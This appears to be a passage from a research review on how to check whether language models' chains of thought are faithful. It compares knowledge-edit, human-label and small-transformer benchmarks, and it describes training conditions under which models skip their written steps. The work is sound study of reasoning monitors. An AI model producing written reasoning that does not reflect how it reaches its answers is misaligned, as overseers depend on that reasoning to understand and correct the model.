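To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such explanations by editing the facts a model relies on. In one example, one edited version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful for the first version and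 unfaithful for the second.

They call the score causal diagnosticity:

D(F) = number of pairs in which test F scores the faithful explanation higher / number of pairs

They treat 0.5 as chance. In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves to fit the edits. The table gives the scores of five tests that apply to chains of thought, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it. The first four tests come from Lanham and colleagues. CC-SHAP compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation.

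| Test | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the explanation short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Rewording | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
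| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Rewording was the most reliable test, scoring significantly above chance in five of the eight cases, but its score never exceeded 0.61. On the multi-step questions, which are the closest to a chain of thought, no test was significantly better than chance. Scores did not clearly improve on the tests that Zaman and Srivastava repeated with larger Qwen models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

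The known truth is uncertain because the edits may not always have worked. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should be less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true in the fact-checking task but less than half the time in the analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on analogies is hard to interpret. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the two best fact-checking scores fell from 0.82 and 0.75 to 0.46 and 0.48. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the scores from the two ways of editing on this task, but two other tests that scored almost zero both times push the correlation up.

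The formula also counts ties as failures. A test that only gives a verdict of faithful or unfaithful often gives both explanations the same verdict, so it scores far below 0.5 even if it never picks the wrong one. On fact-checking, the all-or-nothing version of the test that cuts the explanation short scored 0.03, compared with 0.75 for the version based on probabilities. Probabilities are more useful in practice, since an experimenter learns nothing from a tie, but 0.5 isn't the right baseline for an all-or-nothing test.

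*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids editing by using tasks designed so that the model's output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place. It uses these tasks to label 3,066 traces from ten models. Most existing tests scored close to chance, and they did worse on longer traces. The best test for whole traces had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, with 0.59, where chance is 0.5. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, labels of this kind are tied to particular tasks, so a test that did poorly on these tasks might do better on others, and one that did well might do worse.

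### Tests against human labels

Labels can also come from people. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares text-based tests with human judgements of whether individual traces are faithful. On logic questions, the test that adds mistakes matched the human judgements slightly to moderately better than chance, depending on the model. The test that removes steps matched them less often than chance in three of four models.

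Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the same benchmark to score removal tests and written graphs against the same labels. These are the AUROCs for 633 traces from two open-weight models:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Removing steps, with a larger effect taken as more faithful | 0.349 |
| Written graph: how close it is to a single line | 0.530 |
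| Written graph: how far back a step reaches for a premise | 0.543 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Verdict of a prompted language model | 0.771 |

The removal test did worse than chance. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 in traces that people judged faithful and 0.405 in those they judged to be rationalisations. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can derive the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalisation is more closely tied to the answer it supports. The models behind many of the faithful traces behave like the fallback model described above, and the test misclassifies them as the question model.

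The human labels are an imperfect standard because people judged the text without access to the computation. A reader would call the raspberry trace faithful for all three imagined models. Also, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful have wrong answers, so a signal can score well by detecting errors. The two graph rows describe only the shape of the written graph, which nobody compared with anything inside the network, so they aren't evidence against graph-based methods in general.

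### Small transformers trained to follow or skip a step

Ideally, researchers would test these methods on a network that writes a trace and whose algorithm they know. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, come part of the way. They trained transformers with three layers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each example has a question, one written step and an answer:

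2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Suppose an experimenter changes the written 18 to 30. A model that works from the step writes 11, while one that works from the question still writes 96. Wang and colleagues call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning, which correspond to the trace and question models. They also found a mixed mode, in which the model gives the answer implied by both the step and the question when they agree, but spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflict.

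The model's mode depended on how often the researchers put errors into the questions and the steps in its training data. The answers were always correct for the original question, so the model could learn to rely on whichever of the two was less often corrupted. With errors in 10% of questions and 1% of steps, the model stayed in the stepwise mode. With errors in 10% of both, it ended in the mixed mode. With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, it passed through the stepwise and mixed modes and ended by skipping the step.

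When the steps contained no errors, the model could have learned to answer from either the step or the question, since both give perfect answers, but it learned to use the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference in training for simpler rules, because reaching the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. When they made the question harder relative to the step, it took more errors in the steps before models began to skip them. This suggests that a model may use its written steps because they make the answer simpler to compute, even if it could manage without them.

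In the mixed mode, the model uses the step and the question together, so two ways of scoring a text edit give different results. An edit will usually change the model's most likely answer. If we count any change, we conclude that the model uses the step, but if we require the predicted answer, 11, we conclude that it doesn't.

These networks can't be used to check text edits independently, because Wang and colleagues identified the modes by editing the step and looking at the output. Researchers could still use them to check the other methods, for instance by testing whether masking or an attribution graph shows an arrow from the step in stepwise models but not in skip-step models. To check text edits, they would have to work out each network's algorithm from its weights. The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues has a known algorithm but doesn't write a trace.

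### Assumptions, errors and costs

| Method | What it assumes | What it measures | Typical error | Cost | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edits | The model treats altered text like its own | Whether the answer follows a changed step | Misses a step if the model repairs the error or reads another copy | One continuation per edit | Not needed |
| Interchange patches | The patch carries the step's result and little else | Whether the answer follows a changed value at one place and layer | Misses a step at the wrong layer, or changes other information too | One run per place and layer, plus the source run | Needed |
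| Path cuts and sentence masks | Hiding text doesn't disturb the rest of the computation | How much later predictions depend on reading a step | Misses repeated results, and picks up wording and disruption | One run per path or sentence | Needed |
| Probes | A simple function can read the information | Whether the information is present | Finds information the network doesn't use | Labelled examples, then one run per trace | Needed |
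| Attribution graphs | The replacement model works like the original | Which features contributed to one token | Leaves out what directs attention, and stops at error nodes | Training a replacement model, then one graph per token | Needed |

Even text edits need an interface that lets the experimenter write part of the trace, so they can't be used when a company hides its model's reasoning or doesn't let users supply the beginning of it. Tests that use probabilities also need an interface that returns them.

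The methods require very different amounts of computation on long traces. Traces in the experiments of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences. For a trace of that length, masking each sentence in turn takes 144 runs over a fixed text. Patching each sentence separately at every layer of a 36-layer network takes 5,184 runs, plus the source runs. Resampling 100 times from each sentence requires the model to write about 14,400 new continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

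The methods that need less compute give less specific results. Masking scores all 10,000 or so pairs of sentences in those 144 runs, but a score measures only whether a prediction changed, not whether it changed to what the written graph implies. Interchange patching lets researchers predict the exact new answer, but each patch tests only one dependency and needs a source problem with the right intermediate value. Researchers can use a mask or gradient graph to pick out a few dependencies, then test those with patches at several layers and with text edits that change every copy of the result. Any dependency the mask or gradient graph misses, as masking does with the fallback model, would go untested, so they should also test some pairs that are connected in the written graph but not in the internal one.
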